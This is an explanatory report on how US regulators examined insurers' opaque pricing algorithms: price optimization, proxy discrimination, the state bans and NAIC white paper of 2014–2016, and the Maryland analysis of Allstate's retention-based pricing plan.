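# What insurance regulators learned from auditing opaque pricing algorithms

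## How insurance prices are set, filed and judged

Insurance regulators license insurers, monitor their finances and police what they charge. In the United States each state has its own regulator, and the states agree on common guidance through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Since 2014, regulators there and in Britain have had to judge prices produced by statistical models they could not easily inspect, and they have spent much of their effort on two suspected harms. One is price optimization, which means adjusting prices away from expected cost to serve a business goal, typically by estimating how customers react to price. The other is proxy discrimination, which means using a permitted variable that draws some of its predictive power from its link with race or another protected trait. Outside auditors of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models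 of the day, now face a similar problem, since they too must judge a complicated system whose owner knows far more about it than they do. To follow the insurance cases, a reader needs some knowledge of how a car insurance premium is set, what the law requires of it and how much of the process a regulator can see.

### From expected claims to a premium

A grocer knows what a can of soup cost before selling it. An insurer finds out what a policy cost only after the claims have come in, so it has to price from an estimate. In the textbook *Basic Ratemaking*, Werner and Modlin give the sum that the estimate has to satisfy:

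premium = losses + claim-handling expenses + underwriting expenses + underwriting profit

Underwriting expenses here are commissions, advertising, overheads and taxes. The sum should balance for the whole book of business and for each segment of it, so a riskier driver pays more than a safer one.

To set one driver's premium, the insurer picks a reference customer (say, a married man with a $500 deductible in a populous area) and sets a base rate for him. Everyone else pays the base rate multiplied by several rating factors. With a base rate of $500, a factor of 1.25 for a busy territory and a factor of 0.96 for a clean record, the premium is 500 × 1.25 × 0.96 = $600. The rating manual contains the factors, the rules for classifying drivers and the order of the calculations.

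Most large insurers estimate the factors with generalized linear models (GLMs), a family of regression methods. Goldburd, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Linear Models for Insurance Rating*, work through a small invented case. An insurer has 972 past claims, each with its size and the driver's age and marital status. The software looks for the coefficients that best fit the data and returns:

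ln(expected claim) = 5.8 + 0.1 × age − 0.15 (if married)

For a married 25-year-old, the right-hand side comes to 8.15, and undoing the logarithm gives an expected claim of about $3,463. Since the exponential of a sum is a product, the same prediction can be written as $330.30 × 12.182 × 0.861, a base amount times two rating factors (rounding adds a dollar). The logarithm is useful because the model's output can go straight into a rating manual and no combination of discounts can push a premium below zero. Multiplying the expected size of a claim by the expected number of claims gives the expected claims cost for that class of driver.

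A GLM can model more than claims. Goldburd and colleagues note that it can also estimate the probability of an event, and the first event they list is whether a policyholder will renew. Insurers have long tracked overall renewal rates. If 100,000 customers get a renewal offer and 85,000 accept, the retention ratio is 85%. A retention model estimates each customer's probability of renewing under different price changes. An insurer can build one with the same technique and much the same customer records it uses to predict crashes.

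### The gap between the indicated and the selected rate

The indicated rate is the price needed to cover expected claims, expenses and a reasonable profit. The selected rate is the price the insurer chooses to charge. The two often differ for ordinary reasons, such as a cheaper competitor, a regulator who will not accept a big increase, or a computer system that cannot handle a new variable. Werner and Modlin note that even a company that is very confident in its analysis may decide to charge something other than the indicated rate. According to NAIC's *Price Optimization White Paper* (2015), insurers once used judgment to adjust the rate for a whole territory, but in the years before 2014 they became able to use models to adjust it for narrow classes and potentially for single customers.

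Two hypothetical drivers have the same car, address and record. Each has expected claims of $420, expenses of $150 and a profit allowance of $30, so the indicated rate for both is $600. The insurer charges one driver $600 but charges the other $690 because a retention model predicts that he will stay.

The extra $90 doesn't cover any extra risk. Leaving aside commissions and taxes that rise with the premium, it raises the insurer's profit on the second driver from $30 to $120. The insurer therefore makes more money from customers like him even if the increase drives away more than half of them. It loses far fewer than that if it uses a model to identify the customers who will stay.

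### What the law asks of a rate

Nearly every state requires that personal insurance rates not be "excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory". Illinois was an exception when the NAIC white paper appeared, applying the rule only to workers' compensation and medical liability cover. The wording goes back to NAIC model laws, which are templates with no force until a legislature enacts them. Two of these, numbers 1775 and 1776, define rates as unfairly discriminatory when price differences do not "reflect equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses", with some leeway for what an insurer can manage in practice. A third, number 1780, leaves the definition to each state's regulations.

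Colorado's *Standards for rates*, Colorado Revised Statutes (2020), uses nearly identical language and also defines the other two terms. A rate is excessive if it is likely to produce an unreasonably high long-run profit, or if expenses are unreasonably high for the service. It is inadequate if it clearly cannot cover projected losses and expenses, or if its continued use would tend to create a monopoly.

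The three tests detect different problems. Suppose the insurer charges the loyal driver $690 and offers $510 to a driver with the same expected costs who is more likely to switch insurers. The average price is still $600 and total profit is on target, so a regulator looking for excessive profit finds nothing wrong. Only comparing the two drivers' prices reveals the practice, which is why nearly all the argument over price optimization has been about unfair discrimination.

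Insurers can defend a gap between the indicated and selected rates, which proves little on its own. An indicated rate is only an estimate, the definition allows for "practical limitations", and Colorado lists judgment among the factors that deserve consideration in setting rates. The counterargument is that the judgment should concern cost, and a customer's reluctance to shop around is not a cost. The Casualty Actuarial Society, the professional body for these actuaries, has long had a principle to that effect, under which a fair rate is a sound estimate of the future costs of an individual risk transfer. Its board voted in December 2020 to rescind the document containing that principle, then reinstated it the following May. Insurance Journal reported in *They're Back! Actuarial Society, Under Pressure, Reinstates Ratemaking Rules* (2021) that critics had objected to the deletion because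 it created an opening for price optimization.

Many newcomers misunderstand "discrimination" in insurance pricing, which is defined in terms of cost rather than equality between groups. If one group of drivers has higher expected claims than another, an insurer that charges the first group more on average complies with the standard, and one that charges both the same might be violating it. A difference in average price between groups, whatever its cause, is called a demographic disparity and does not by itself violate the cost standard.

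### Accurate about cost, and still a stand-in for race

A made-up example shows the gap this leaves. An insurer covers 2,000 drivers, half from group A and half from group B, and the state forbids it to use group membership. Group B drivers have higher expected claims for a reason the rating plan does not measure, such as the roads they commute on. The insurer knows which drivers rent and which own their homes. Homeownership is a realistic choice because Werner and Modlin list it among the typical underwriting characteristics for car insurance.

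| | Group A drivers | Group B drivers | Average expected claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renters | 200, at $400 each | 800, at $500 each | $480 |
| Homeowners | 800, at $400 each | 200, at $500 each | $420 |

Renters cost $60 more on average. A GLM would find the difference, and the resulting factor (480/420, or about 1.14) would be correct. But within each group, renters and owners cost the same, so the variable is predictive only because it is linked to the group. A renter from group A pays for $480 of expected claims but generates $400. The factor raises the average amount group B drivers pay for from $450 to $468 and lowers it for group A drivers from $450 to $432.

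Suppose instead that the variable is recent at-fault crashes, and that drivers who have had one cost $200 more than other drivers in the same group. If group B has more such crashes, its average premium will again be higher. This is still a demographic disparity, but the variable now predicts cost among people of the same group, and formal proxy tests build on that comparison. Real variables usually predict some cost within groups and also partly stand in for group membership, which makes them hard to judge.

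*From GLMs to Comprehensive Insurance Pricing* (Chalk, Deacon and colleagues, 2025) lists this problem among the practical challenges for actuaries, who must decide how to remove a forbidden variable's effect from a model and whether then to allow variables correlated with it. The cost standard is of little help to them, because the renter factor reflects expected losses quite accurately. Some legislators want to write a rule to settle the question. The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), a body of state lawmakers that drafts model laws, defines proxy discrimination in its *Property/Casualty Insurance Modernization Act* (2026) and classes it as unfairly discriminatory in all kinds of insurance.

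Regulators need different evidence to detect the two harms. Price optimization is a departure from cost, so a regulator who has both the indicated and the selected rates can look for it. Proxy discrimination can occur even when every selected rate equals the indicated one. To find it, a regulator needs to know or estimate which group each customer belongs to, and insurers' rating plans don't include race.

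### What regulators get to see

Regulators usually get their information from the rate filing, the documents in which an insurer shows how it calculates premiums and why. When they receive it depends on the state. NAIC's *Rate Filing Methods for Property/Casualty Insurance, Workers' Compensation, Title* (2025) sorts the rules into several systems. The main ones are listed below.

| System | When the regulator sees the rates | Example covering car insurance |
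|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Before use; the insurer waits for approval | California |
| Flex rating | Before use, with approval needed only for changes beyond a set percentage | Connecticut has a variant: changes of up to 6% can take effect on the day of filing |
| File and use | Before use; no approval needed, but the regulator can disapprove later | Colorado |
| Use and file | Within a set period after the rates take effect | Illinois (10 days) |
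| No file | On request; the insurer keeps the records | Wyoming, while the market counts as competitive |

In many states, a "deemer" provision weakens even prior approval by treating rates as approved if the regulator has not rejected them within a set period, often 30 or 60 days. Britain has no such approval system. Werner and Modlin describe its rate regulation as much less rigid than American regulation and more reliant on competition.

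A filing lists an insurer's prices and rating factors with supporting arguments, and sometimes shows the indicated factors next to the selected ones, but it does not show what particular customers paid. A regulator can get that information through a data call, an order that insurers hand over specified data. State regulators issued one in 2024 through the NAIC (2024) on the affordability and availability of homeowners' insurance. A data call can put many firms' figures in one format, so it suits questions about outcomes across a market. How much it explains depends on what the regulator requested, because premiums alone do not show why a model produced them.

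The most intrusive of the three tools is the market conduct examination, a formal inspection of how an insurer treats customers. According to the *Insurance Market Conduct Examination Public Policy Review* (2000), these were mostly "rate examinations" before the 1970s, in which examiners checked that insurers charged the rates they had filed. Modern examinations also cover underwriting, claims, marketing and complaints. Under NCOIL's *Market Conduct Surveillance Model Law* (2025), a regulator starts with market analysis and considers letters, interviews and written questions before opening a targeted on-site examination. Examiners may review documents at their own office or wherever the insurer keeps its records. They can reach internal material that never appears in a filing, but the model law requires at least 60 days' notice of the examination, with the reasons, scope and budget. The firm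 also gets a chance to fix the problem first. A drafting note advises states to treat answers to data calls as part of the same process and to protect their confidentiality, so outsiders may learn little of what the regulator found.

### Three ways a pricing model can be opaque

Complexity is the most familiar source of opacity. A GLM is among the easiest pricing models to read because each factor is a listed number. But ten variables with ten levels each produce ten billion possible customer profiles, and small changes to many factors can compound into a large price change for one customer. One model can also feed into another. Chalk and colleagues describe building a separate credit model and using its score as an input to the main one. This lets the insurer easily see the total effect of credit, but a regulator who has only the main model can't see what went into the score. The NAIC's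 2015 white paper conceded that regulators lacked the data to evaluate most insurers' modeling and calculations independently, and had to rely on insurers to present accurate and complete information.

Trade secrecy keeps other material from the public, even when it is simple. Insurers treat their underwriting guidelines as proprietary where the law allows, and those guidelines can determine which of a group's companies, or which price tier within a company, a driver is placed in. Werner and Modlin observe that insurers have increasingly labelled new predictive variables as underwriting criteria, and that some gained a competitive advantage because this made their rating less transparent.

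A regulator can read every page of a filing and still miss adjustments made outside the filed plan. In 2015 state regulators reported few filings that identified price optimization. The NAIC white paper suggested that insurers might not be disclosing it clearly, or might be using it in ways that were not directly part of the plan. It can be hard to spot in renewal caps, which many insurers use to limit how far a premium may move in one year and spare customers a shock when the rating plan changes. If decreases are capped at 8%, a driver who paid $750 under the old plan and should pay $600 under the new one will be billed $690. This is an ordinary transition rule if every customer has the same cap, but it is price optimization if the insurer sets the cap by how likely each customer is to stay. The factor tables and this driver's bill look the same in both cases.

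## How US states defined and banned price optimization, 2014 to 2016

State regulators learned about price optimization mainly from outside sources rather than from insurers' filings. In 2013 Earnix, a company that sells pricing software, surveyed 73 executives and pricing specialists at car insurers in the United States and Canada. According to Earnix's *Insurance Companies are Increasingly Using Advanced Analytics to Better Understand Customers*, 74% of insurers with more than $1 billion in premiums already used algorithms to optimize their prices or planned to do so soon. Across the full survey, 45% were current users. The sample was small (the published percentages would fit 14 people out of 31), and Earnix had a product to sell. Even so, the figure was hard to reconcile with the filings, few of which mentioned the technique.

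The Consumer Federation of America, an association of more than 250 consumer groups, treated the survey as evidence of illegal pricing. In August 2013 its insurance director, J. Robert Hunter, a former Texas insurance commissioner, wrote to state commissioners to ask whether they had approved any price optimization and whether they had looked for unapproved use. A few days later the group published *Auto Insurers Using Unfairly Discriminatory Pricing System* (2013).

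Letters attached to the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Response to Earnix March17 Presentation* (2014) show that actuaries had been arguing about the practice before that. At a Casualty Actuarial Society webinar in October 2012, one panelist said regulators were "at an incredible disadvantage" in analyzing such methods. Asked whether actuarial standards had to change to accommodate price optimization, a panelist said yes: "We need a safe harbor." The society then drafted new ratemaking principles that gave marketing goals and competition a role in "determining the final price". Hunter objected, as did California's commissioner and the chair of an NAIC task force, and the society told Hunter it would reconsider.

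In March 2014 Earnix presented its product to an NAIC study group, and Hunter compared the presentation with the company's earlier marketing. In 2013 Earnix had defined price optimization as using algorithms to meet business goals, and gave "maximizing profitability" as an example. In the presentation, it told regulators that the software provided "suggested competitive adjustments" and that profit maximization was a misconception in US insurance. Earnix did not use the word "elasticity", which was common in its marketing. The company's consulting actuary conceded that price optimization "is not an actuarial tool at all". Hunter was campaigning for a ban, but he was quoting Earnix's own documents. He added that, until very recently, most regulators had not known that insurers in their states were using the technique.

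### Ratebook, hybrid and individual optimization

The 2015 NAIC white paper describes three forms of price optimization, using categories from Towers Watson, a consulting firm that also sold the software. In ratebook optimization, an algorithm searches for new values for the factors already in the rating plan. In hybrid optimization, the insurer keeps the cost-based factors and adds another based on a model of customer demand. In individual optimization, the software sets each customer's price from that customer's expected cost and expected reaction to the price, without a table of factors. This last method is thought to be more common in insurance abroad and in American retail.

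Small changes to a ratebook can compound. On one of Earnix's slides, optimization moved two of a young driver's three factors, from 2.40 to 2.45 and from 0.80 to 0.82, which raised the premium by 4.6%. Hunter added five hypothetical increases of 2.5% to 6.3% and got a total of 24.9%, or roughly $300 on a $500 base rate. He assumed every change raised the premium, so this is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

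An insurer can constrain any of the three forms by setting limits on the output. A common limit keeps each price between the current price and the indicated one.

Insurers argued that the critics were really objecting to individual optimization. The Casualty Actuarial Society said that ratebook optimization had no mechanism for charging different premiums to customers with the same risk profile. That is true, but only because a risk profile is the set of characteristics in the insurer's own rating plan, so two customers with the same characteristics pay the same premium whatever the rates are. The insurer can still overcharge everyone in a class that seldom switches.

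### Maryland's bulletin and the states that followed

Maryland's regulator acted first, issuing a bulletin on October 31, 2014, that is described in Insurance Journal's *Maryland Insurers Using ‘Price Optimization’ Ordered to File Corrective Action Plan* (2014). It needed no new statute because the state's Court of Appeals had defined unfair discrimination in 1997 as treating customers of the same class differently because of "something other than actuarial risk", and a customer's willingness to stay is not an actuarial risk. The bulletin included an example from a software developer whose model factored in whether a policyholder had ever complained. People who complain are less likely to accept an increase, so the model tends to give them lower prices, and customers who have never complained pay more.

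The regulator had seen price optimization in some filings but told Insurance Journal that "we do not yet know the full extent of the practice". It therefore required any insurer using the technique to identify itself by January 1, 2015, list the affected types of insurance, explain how it used the technique, give the filing numbers and propose dates for a correction.

In December 2014 the Consumer Federation of America accused Allstate of price optimization, and the company called the allegations inaccurate (Insurance Journal, *Price Optimization Allegations Challenged, NAIC Investigating Practice*, 2014). On January 29, 2015, Ohio issued its bulletin banning the practice (Kaminski Leduc, *The Use of Price Optimization in Insurance Ratemaking*, a research report for Connecticut's legislature, 2015). Ohio law already required differences among risks to have a "demonstrable probable effect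 on losses or expenses" (PropertyCasualty360, *Ohio bans insurer use of price optimization*, 2015). Insurers had until the end of June to comply.

California followed on February 18 with a notice to more than 750 insurers that set a six-month deadline (Insurance Journal, 2015). Its definition, quoted in Locke Lord's *California department bans price optimization* (2015), covers any way of considering how much more one customer, or one class of customers, is willing to pay than others. Because it includes classes, the definition also covers ratebook optimization.

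Before taking a position on price optimization, New York's Department of Financial Services wrote to hundreds of insurers on March 18, 2015, according to Insurance Journal's *New York DFS Opens Inquiry Into Price Optimization*. The letter asked about both formal optimization models and "less formal" considerations. It covered rate filings and the placing of customers in price tiers, and it asked whether insurers looked at retention or the likelihood of shopping around before they set a factor or a tier. These questions were better than simply asking whether insurers used price optimization, because an insurer could not truthfully avoid them by calling the practice something else. But the public learned little from the answers. Aaron Sankin, a reporter at The Markup, requested them in 2019, and the correspondence in his *Price Optimization Letter Responses* ends in January 2020, when the request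 was withdrawn. New York was still among 30 states with no public position against the practice when Consumer Reports wrote *CR letter calling on state insurance commissioners to condemn “price optimization” by auto insurers*.

The industry responded most sharply to Florida's memorandum of May 14, 2015. By January 2016, at least fifteen states and the District of Columbia had issued a notice or stated a policy against price optimization. Some went further, including Rhode Island, which added a question about non-risk factors to its filing form and threatened to discipline insurers that failed to disclose them, as Insurance Journal reported. Missouri's director was worried about older customers, who tend to be loyal, according to Insurance Journal's *Missouri Joins Other States in Barring Insurers’ Use of Price Optimization* (2016).

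### What exactly the states had banned

The definitions in circulation by then did not describe the same thing.

| Who | What price optimization means |
|---|---|
| Casualty Actuarial Society | Adding models of customer demand to models of claims cost, to suggest price adjustments for each segment |
| American Academy of Actuaries | A modeling technique that combines expected cost and expected demand to meet a business objective |
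| Towers Watson | A systematic process for adjusting cost-based prices to meet business objectives within constraints |
| Earnix, to regulators | A statistical way to find a rating plan that better fits the competitive environment, within the rules |
| Ohio | Varying premiums by factors unrelated to risk, to charge each customer the most the market will bear |
| California | Any method of considering an individual's or a class's willingness to pay more |
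| Florida | Modifying a premium to maximize retention, profit, premium volume or market share |
| Consumer Federation of America | Setting premiums by the most a consumer will pay instead of by projected cost |

The actuaries and vendors define price optimization as a technique that an insurer could use lawfully. Ohio and the consumer group define it as an abuse, so any practice that fits their definitions is almost necessarily illegal. Florida defines it by the insurer's purpose, which makes its definition very broad, because insurers make nearly every pricing decision for profit or market share.

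In Insurance Journal's *Florida Bans Price Optimization; Insurers Question Definition* (2015), Alex Hageli of the Property Casualty Insurers Association of America said that insurers often phase in a large, justified increase over several years, sometimes at a regulator's request, and that Florida's wording might cover this. He asked what the state meant by "price optimization" and by maximizing profit. The American Academy of Actuaries (2015) was also concerned that some bulletins appeared to restrict long-standing practices, such as considering competitors' rates. It suggested that states look instead for five elements: estimates of cost, estimates of market conditions, a business target, constraints, and an algorithm that combines them.

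In *Price Optimization; Notice 2015-06* (2015), Pennsylvania's regulator described its prohibition of price optimization as "longstanding" and restated the underlying rule that customers with identical risk classifications must pay the same premium.

### The NAIC white paper

An NAIC task force of actuaries and regulators finished its white paper in November 2015, and the full NAIC adopted it the following April. As guidance, it left each state to interpret its own law. The task force decided against recommending any definition, since companies used the term for retention models, profit maximization, competitive analysis and more. It did name four things that it considered inconsistent with the ban on unfair discrimination:

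- price elasticity of demand
- propensity to shop for insurance
- retention adjustments at an individual level
- a policyholder's propensity to ask questions or file complaints

Because of the phrase "at an individual level," an insurer could read the white paper's list as allowing retention adjustments applied to a whole class. The list's item on retention does not mention classes, and the paper's model bulletin describes elasticity in terms of how an individual policyholder will react. California's notice, by contrast, covered a class's willingness to pay.

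The task force also recommended that two customers with the same risk profile pay the same premium for the same coverage. This rules out secret adjustments for individual customers but does little about the ratebook form. An insurer could also satisfy it with a hybrid plan by filing the new demand-based factor as another characteristic, which would give loyal and disloyal customers different profiles. A separate recommendation would prevent this. It said states should disallow any adjustment, inside or outside the rating plan, that the insurer cannot show to be cost-based or in compliance with the state's rating law.

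A cap on price changes could still leave customers with the same profile paying different premiums for a while. The model bulletin allows caps applied "on a group basis". The white paper notes that such caps usually last no more than three renewals, and it advises regulators to check a cap's duration, size and effect on other customers' rates.

As a rule of thumb, the task force considered a selected rate acceptable if it fell between the current rate and the indicated rate and rested on reasonable considerations that reflected expected losses and expenses. A rate outside that range could also be acceptable, but the insurer had to disclose it and show that it followed actuarial principles. For example, if a driver pays $500 and the indicated rate is $600, a new rate of $550 is within the range, but the insurer would have to disclose and justify a rate of $650.

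However, optimization software also commonly uses this range as a constraint. Suppose that drivers in two territories all pay $500, have expected claims of $420 and have an indicated rate of $600. A demand model predicts that drivers in the first territory will stay and those in the second will shop around, so the insurer selects $600 for the first and $525 for the second. Both selections lie within the range and neither exceeds the indicated rate, but the $75 difference has no basis in cost. A regulator would have to know why the insurer chose those rates in order to object.

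Under the proposed disclosures, insurers would show the current, indicated and selected value of each factor, explain every deviation, justify differences between new and existing customers, and reveal any demand models and constraints they used. A state could also require insurers to attest, for example, that their indicated rates are based on cost. An appendix listed questions for regulators to ask about a model, including what it maximizes or minimizes, the minimum and maximum value of each constrained variable, and whether each input relates to losses, expenses or risk. Later NAIC guidance on models built on this approach.

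### The industry's defense and the evidence on who shops

Supporters of price optimization said it could keep rates stable. Replacing one GLM with another can change many rating factors at once, and an optimizer can find a version of the new plan that disrupts fewer customers. The Consumer Federation of America replied that there was no evidence of this benefit and that, in decades of filings, insurers had chosen rates below the indicated rates without such software. A uniform cap on premium changes also limits disruption, without predicting which customers will leave.

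A better argument for optimization is that it makes existing judgment systematic, because a model replaces a guess about customers' reactions with a measurement. Robert Hartwig, president of the industry's Insurance Information Institute, said it simply gave "more precision". Earnix added that optimized factors typically stay within the confidence interval of the cost estimate, so they are about as defensible as the indicated factor. Hunter answered that insurers file a single number and no interval, so regulators cannot check this claim, and that choosing the high end for many factors produces a large overcharge. He also pointed out that insurers usually cite competition to explain a rate below the indicated one, and asked Earnix for a filing in which an insurer had used competition to justify going above it. His argument is convincing against increases above the indicated rate but weaker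 against discounts, which are harder to condemn even when they go only to people who shop around.

The two sides also disagreed about whether poorer customers would pay more, and the NAIC collected surveys with conflicting results. In a poll by Hartwig's institute, 68% of people with incomes under $35,000 had compared prices when they last bought car insurance, versus 61% of those with incomes above $100,000. The Insurance Research Council asked about the previous 12 months and found the reverse. The share that had shopped rose from 21% of households with incomes under $20,000 to 26% of those with incomes of $100,000 or more. By race and ethnicity, Black respondents were the most likely to have shopped (33%) and Hispanic respondents the least likely (22%).

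These results can all be true. The institute's poll covers what people did when they were buying, while the council's covers how often they shop around, which is more relevant to a renewal increase. But a gap of five percentage points is modest, and neither survey measured how customers respond to a higher price. Towers Watson made the same distinction about its own software, whose demand models estimate how likely a customer is to renew, not how much the customer shops. The claim that price optimization hurts the poor most was plausible but unproven, and the legal case against the practice didn't depend on it.

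### Whether a ban survives a change of label

Earnix had replaced "elasticity" with "competitive" before any state issued a ban, so regulators had early warning that the vocabulary could change. An insurer might also move the adjustment outside the white paper's scope. The paper did not address price optimization in risk selection or marketing, and it counted placement in a price tier as part of rating only when the tiers belonged to one company. An insurance group that steered customers likely to stay toward a more expensive affiliate would be making an underwriting decision, which the paper did not cover.

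There is less evidence that insurers have done any of this. Doug Heller, Hunter's successor at the Consumer Federation of America, said in Michigan Public's *Bill to ban basing insurance rates on consumer behavior* (2026) that insurers sometimes call price optimization a retention model or a "rating tier" system, but he gave no example. He proposed that executives declare under penalty of perjury that a filing contains no price optimization, using a definition that covers the other names, and that regulators train staff to recognize signs of it.

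It is also unclear why states issued new bans and warnings a decade later. Regulators may have found hidden price optimization, or they may have wanted to respond to angry customers. Michigan's regulator prohibited the practice by bulletin in 2024 and said it closely reviewed all filings for it, but the state still passed a statute (Santiago, 2026, *Michigan bans price optimization in property and casualty ratemaking*). Texas issued a bulletin in September 2026 at the governor's direction, after average homeowners' premiums had risen 79% in six years (Office of the Governor of Texas, 2026, *Governor Abbott Reminds Insurers of Price Optimization Ban Under Texas Law*). West Virginia's commissioner has also warned insurers, without explaining why (Rabb, 2026, *Is Price Optimization Raising its Head Again?*).

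A ban on named practices probably works on insurers that want to comply, and it gives a regulator grounds to reject a filing that discloses one of them. It does not help the regulator detect undisclosed use. That requires a test whose result does not depend on what the insurer calls its model. The white paper included one among its options, a chart of expected loss ratios (expected claims divided by premium) under the old and new prices. In the example of the two territories, the ratio starts at 84% in both. After the change, it is 70% where people tend to stay and 80% where they shop around, even though every selected rate is within the accepted range. The chart has weaknesses, since it relies on the insurer's own claims estimates and a change in the mix of customers can also affect it. The task force left it out of its proposed filing requirements and included the distribution of premium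 changes instead. That distribution would show premiums rising 20% in one territory and 5% in the other, but not that the two had the same expected claims.

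## Allstate's retention model in Maryland and California

In 2013 Allstate, one of the largest US car insurers, told Maryland's regulator that nearly all of its about 93,000 customers in the state were paying outdated premiums. The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology, later published details of the filing. One 36-year-old man in Prince George's County was paying more than $7,500 every six months. Allstate's new risk model put his rate at about half that, but the plan it asked Maryland to approve would have lowered his premium by only $26.

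### Moving customers from an old price to a new one

Allstate did not switch everyone to the new rates at once because some customers' old and new prices were thousands of dollars apart, and the company feared that "extreme premium changes" would make them leave. It therefore calculated each premium twice, once with the old risk model and once with the new one, and added a rating factor called Complementary Group Rating (CGR) to set a price between the two.

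A customer's CGR factor depended on the oldest driver's birthdate and gender, the ZIP code, and the number of years with a previous insurer. The factors ranged from 0.1066 to 9.3823, in a table 1,101 pages long. These extremes are less surprising given how far a customer's current premium could be from the rate the new model indicated. One customer was paying $6,149.75 and had an indicated rate of $1,795.52, but Allstate planned to lower his premium by only $5.83. If CGR simply multiplied the indicated rate, his factor would have been about 3.42.

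Allstate relied partly on two retention models to slow the transition, where an ordinary cap on premium changes would have used one or two numbers. One model estimated the probability that a customer would renew after getting a renewal letter, and the other the probability that a customer would leave mid-policy. The renewal model's inputs included the expected premium change, the last three changes, the current premium, the number of women on the policy and recent increases in the household's home insurance. In a 2015 letter to Louisiana's regulator, Allstate wrote that the models "estimate a customer's propensity to retain in reaction to rate changes".

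This is close to what the NAIC white paper calls hybrid optimization. Because the rating plan included birthdate, hardly any two customers shared a risk profile, so requiring equal premiums for equal profiles would have constrained Allstate very little. The Consumer Federation of America counted nearly 100,000 "micro-segments" in a similar Wisconsin filing. The federation's *Smoking Gun Reveals Allstate's Illegal Auto Insurance Pricing Scheme* (2014) gave an example in which a customer born on January 12, 1968, would pay 30% more than one born on April 9 of that year.

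### The prices Maryland asked to see

Allstate's original filing did not contain individual prices. Maryland's regulators asked follow-up questions, and in 2014 the company sent thousands of pages of documentation, including a record for each of 92,792 policyholders. Each record gave the current premium, the indicated rate and the selected rate, along with the characteristics that determined the CGR factor. Outsiders could compare the three prices to test how the algorithm behaved without access to the algorithm itself.

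The Markup and Consumer Reports later went through hundreds of Allstate's filings and found no other with this kind of data. Rich Piazza, the chief actuary at Louisiana's insurance department, told The Markup that insurers don't lie but "they just don't tell you unless you ask the right set of questions".

Geoffrey Cabin, a Maryland regulator, rejected the plan in May 2014, five months before the state issued its bulletin on price optimization. He wrote that Allstate was not limiting increases in a way that treated "all insureds with like insuring or risk characteristics equally". Cabin had other objections to the filing, but he could make this one by comparing prices, without showing how the retention models worked or what Allstate wanted from them.

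The public record of Maryland's denial was poor. The state's database labels the filing "withdrawn", and Allstate insists that it withdrew the plan. A spokesman for the regulator said Allstate withdrew it only after receiving the denial letter, and that the label makes "no practical difference" internally. But it did matter in Louisiana, where regulators asked Allstate in February 2015 whether any state had rejected CGR, and the company answered that no state had disapproved it. Reporters had to ask Maryland twice for the denial letter, and the first time officials told them it didn't exist.

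### What the reanalysis found

The Markup and Consumer Reports (2020) published their analysis of the Maryland data in February 2020. They dropped 70 policies whose ZIP codes were missing from the census data, which left 92,722.

They began with a linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of the current premium and the indicated rate that best predicts the selected rate. With rounded weights, The Markup reported:

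selected rate = −$34.51 + 0.94 × current premium + 0.12 × indicated rate

An extra dollar of current premium added 94 cents to the selected rate, while an extra dollar of indicated rate added only 12 cents. The equation accounted for 99.4% of the variation in selected rates, which isn't surprising because most premiums would barely have moved. The analysts learned more from its errors, which revealed a cluster of customers whose selected rates were far higher than predicted. This led them to sort all customers into three groups.

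| Group | Policies | Change Allstate proposed | Change the new risk model called for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease or no change | 48,700 (52.5%) | At most 0.5% down; median decrease $1.92 | Median decrease $150.04 |
| Small increase | 42,191 (45.5%) | Up to about 5% | Median increase 21.8% |
| Large increase | 1,831 (2.0%) | 9.5% to 20% | With few exceptions, an increase of $381 or more |

Every customer in the large-increase group was already paying at least $1,883.97 for six months. The median customer was paying $860.49.

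To check the pattern, the analysts trained a decision tree, a model that classifies cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, on 80% of the policies and tested it on the other 20%. Its inputs included the customer's age, gender and years with a previous insurer, as well as income and racial data for the ZIP code. The tree was limited to three questions in a row, and the ones that mattered were whether the customer was due an increase, whether the current premium was above $1,883.97, and whether the increase due was at least $381. It classified 99.69% of the test policies correctly.

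That percentage makes the task look harder than it was. Large increases were rare, so guessing "small increase" for everyone due an increase would have been right about 97.8% of the time. The tree's record on large increases is better evidence. It identified 356 of the 366 in the test data, with seven false alarms. The tree used three questions to reproduce, almost perfectly, the result of an algorithm with dozens of inputs.

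Two 32-year-old men in Prince George's County show the effect. One was paying $814.48 and needed a 21.8% increase to reach his indicated rate, but Allstate proposed 4.8%, or $39.17. The other was paying $2,617.42 and needed a 21.7% increase, and Allstate proposed 20%, or $522.45. The regression equation predicts the cheaper policy's new price to within about $4 but underestimates the other's by more than $300.

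The two men needed very different increases in dollars, about $178 and $568, but the filing also included two 42-year-old women in Baltimore County who both needed about $1,166 more. Allstate proposed to raise one woman's premium of $3,611 by $706 and the other's premium of $1,885 by $86. The second woman's premium was slightly above the $1,883.97 cut-off for a large increase, so the cut-off had some exceptions. The analysts counted 200 customers who met both conditions for a large increase but would have gotten only about 5%.

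Allstate's plan would have overcharged the customers who were due a decrease. They would have lost more than $10.5 million in discounts in the first six months. Drivers aged 63 and over were especially likely to be among them, and the median discount for drivers in that age group who were due a decrease would have been $1.64 instead of $163.79. The Markup called the group facing large increases a "suckers list" of big spenders. This is a fair description of unequal treatment, but CGR was meant to set a price between the current premium and the indicated rate, so a driver facing a 20% increase would generally still have paid no more than Allstate's own estimate of the right price.

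Large increases went disproportionately to men, to drivers aged 41 to 62, and to people in ZIP codes where at least 75% of residents were not white. The analysts knew the racial makeup of each ZIP code but not the race of individual customers, and did not test whether the racial disparity remained among customers with similar expected costs.

The filing also did not give the number of drivers on each policy, so some "big spenders" may have been large households with several cars. Current premium was an input to both retention models, and Consumer Reports inferred that Allstate expected people with expensive policies not to shop around. That is plausible, but the filing omitted the models' predictions, so nobody outside the company could compare a customer's predicted loyalty with the proposed increase. Maryland never allowed the plan to take effect, and Allstate builds a different version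 of its models for each state.

### Allstate's defense and its record in other states

Allstate declined to answer the reporters' detailed questions. It received the analysis and the code three months before publication and raised no specific problem with the statistics. A spokeswoman said that the plan aimed to "minimize customer disruption and provide competitive prices" and that the coverage was misleading because the company had never used the plan.

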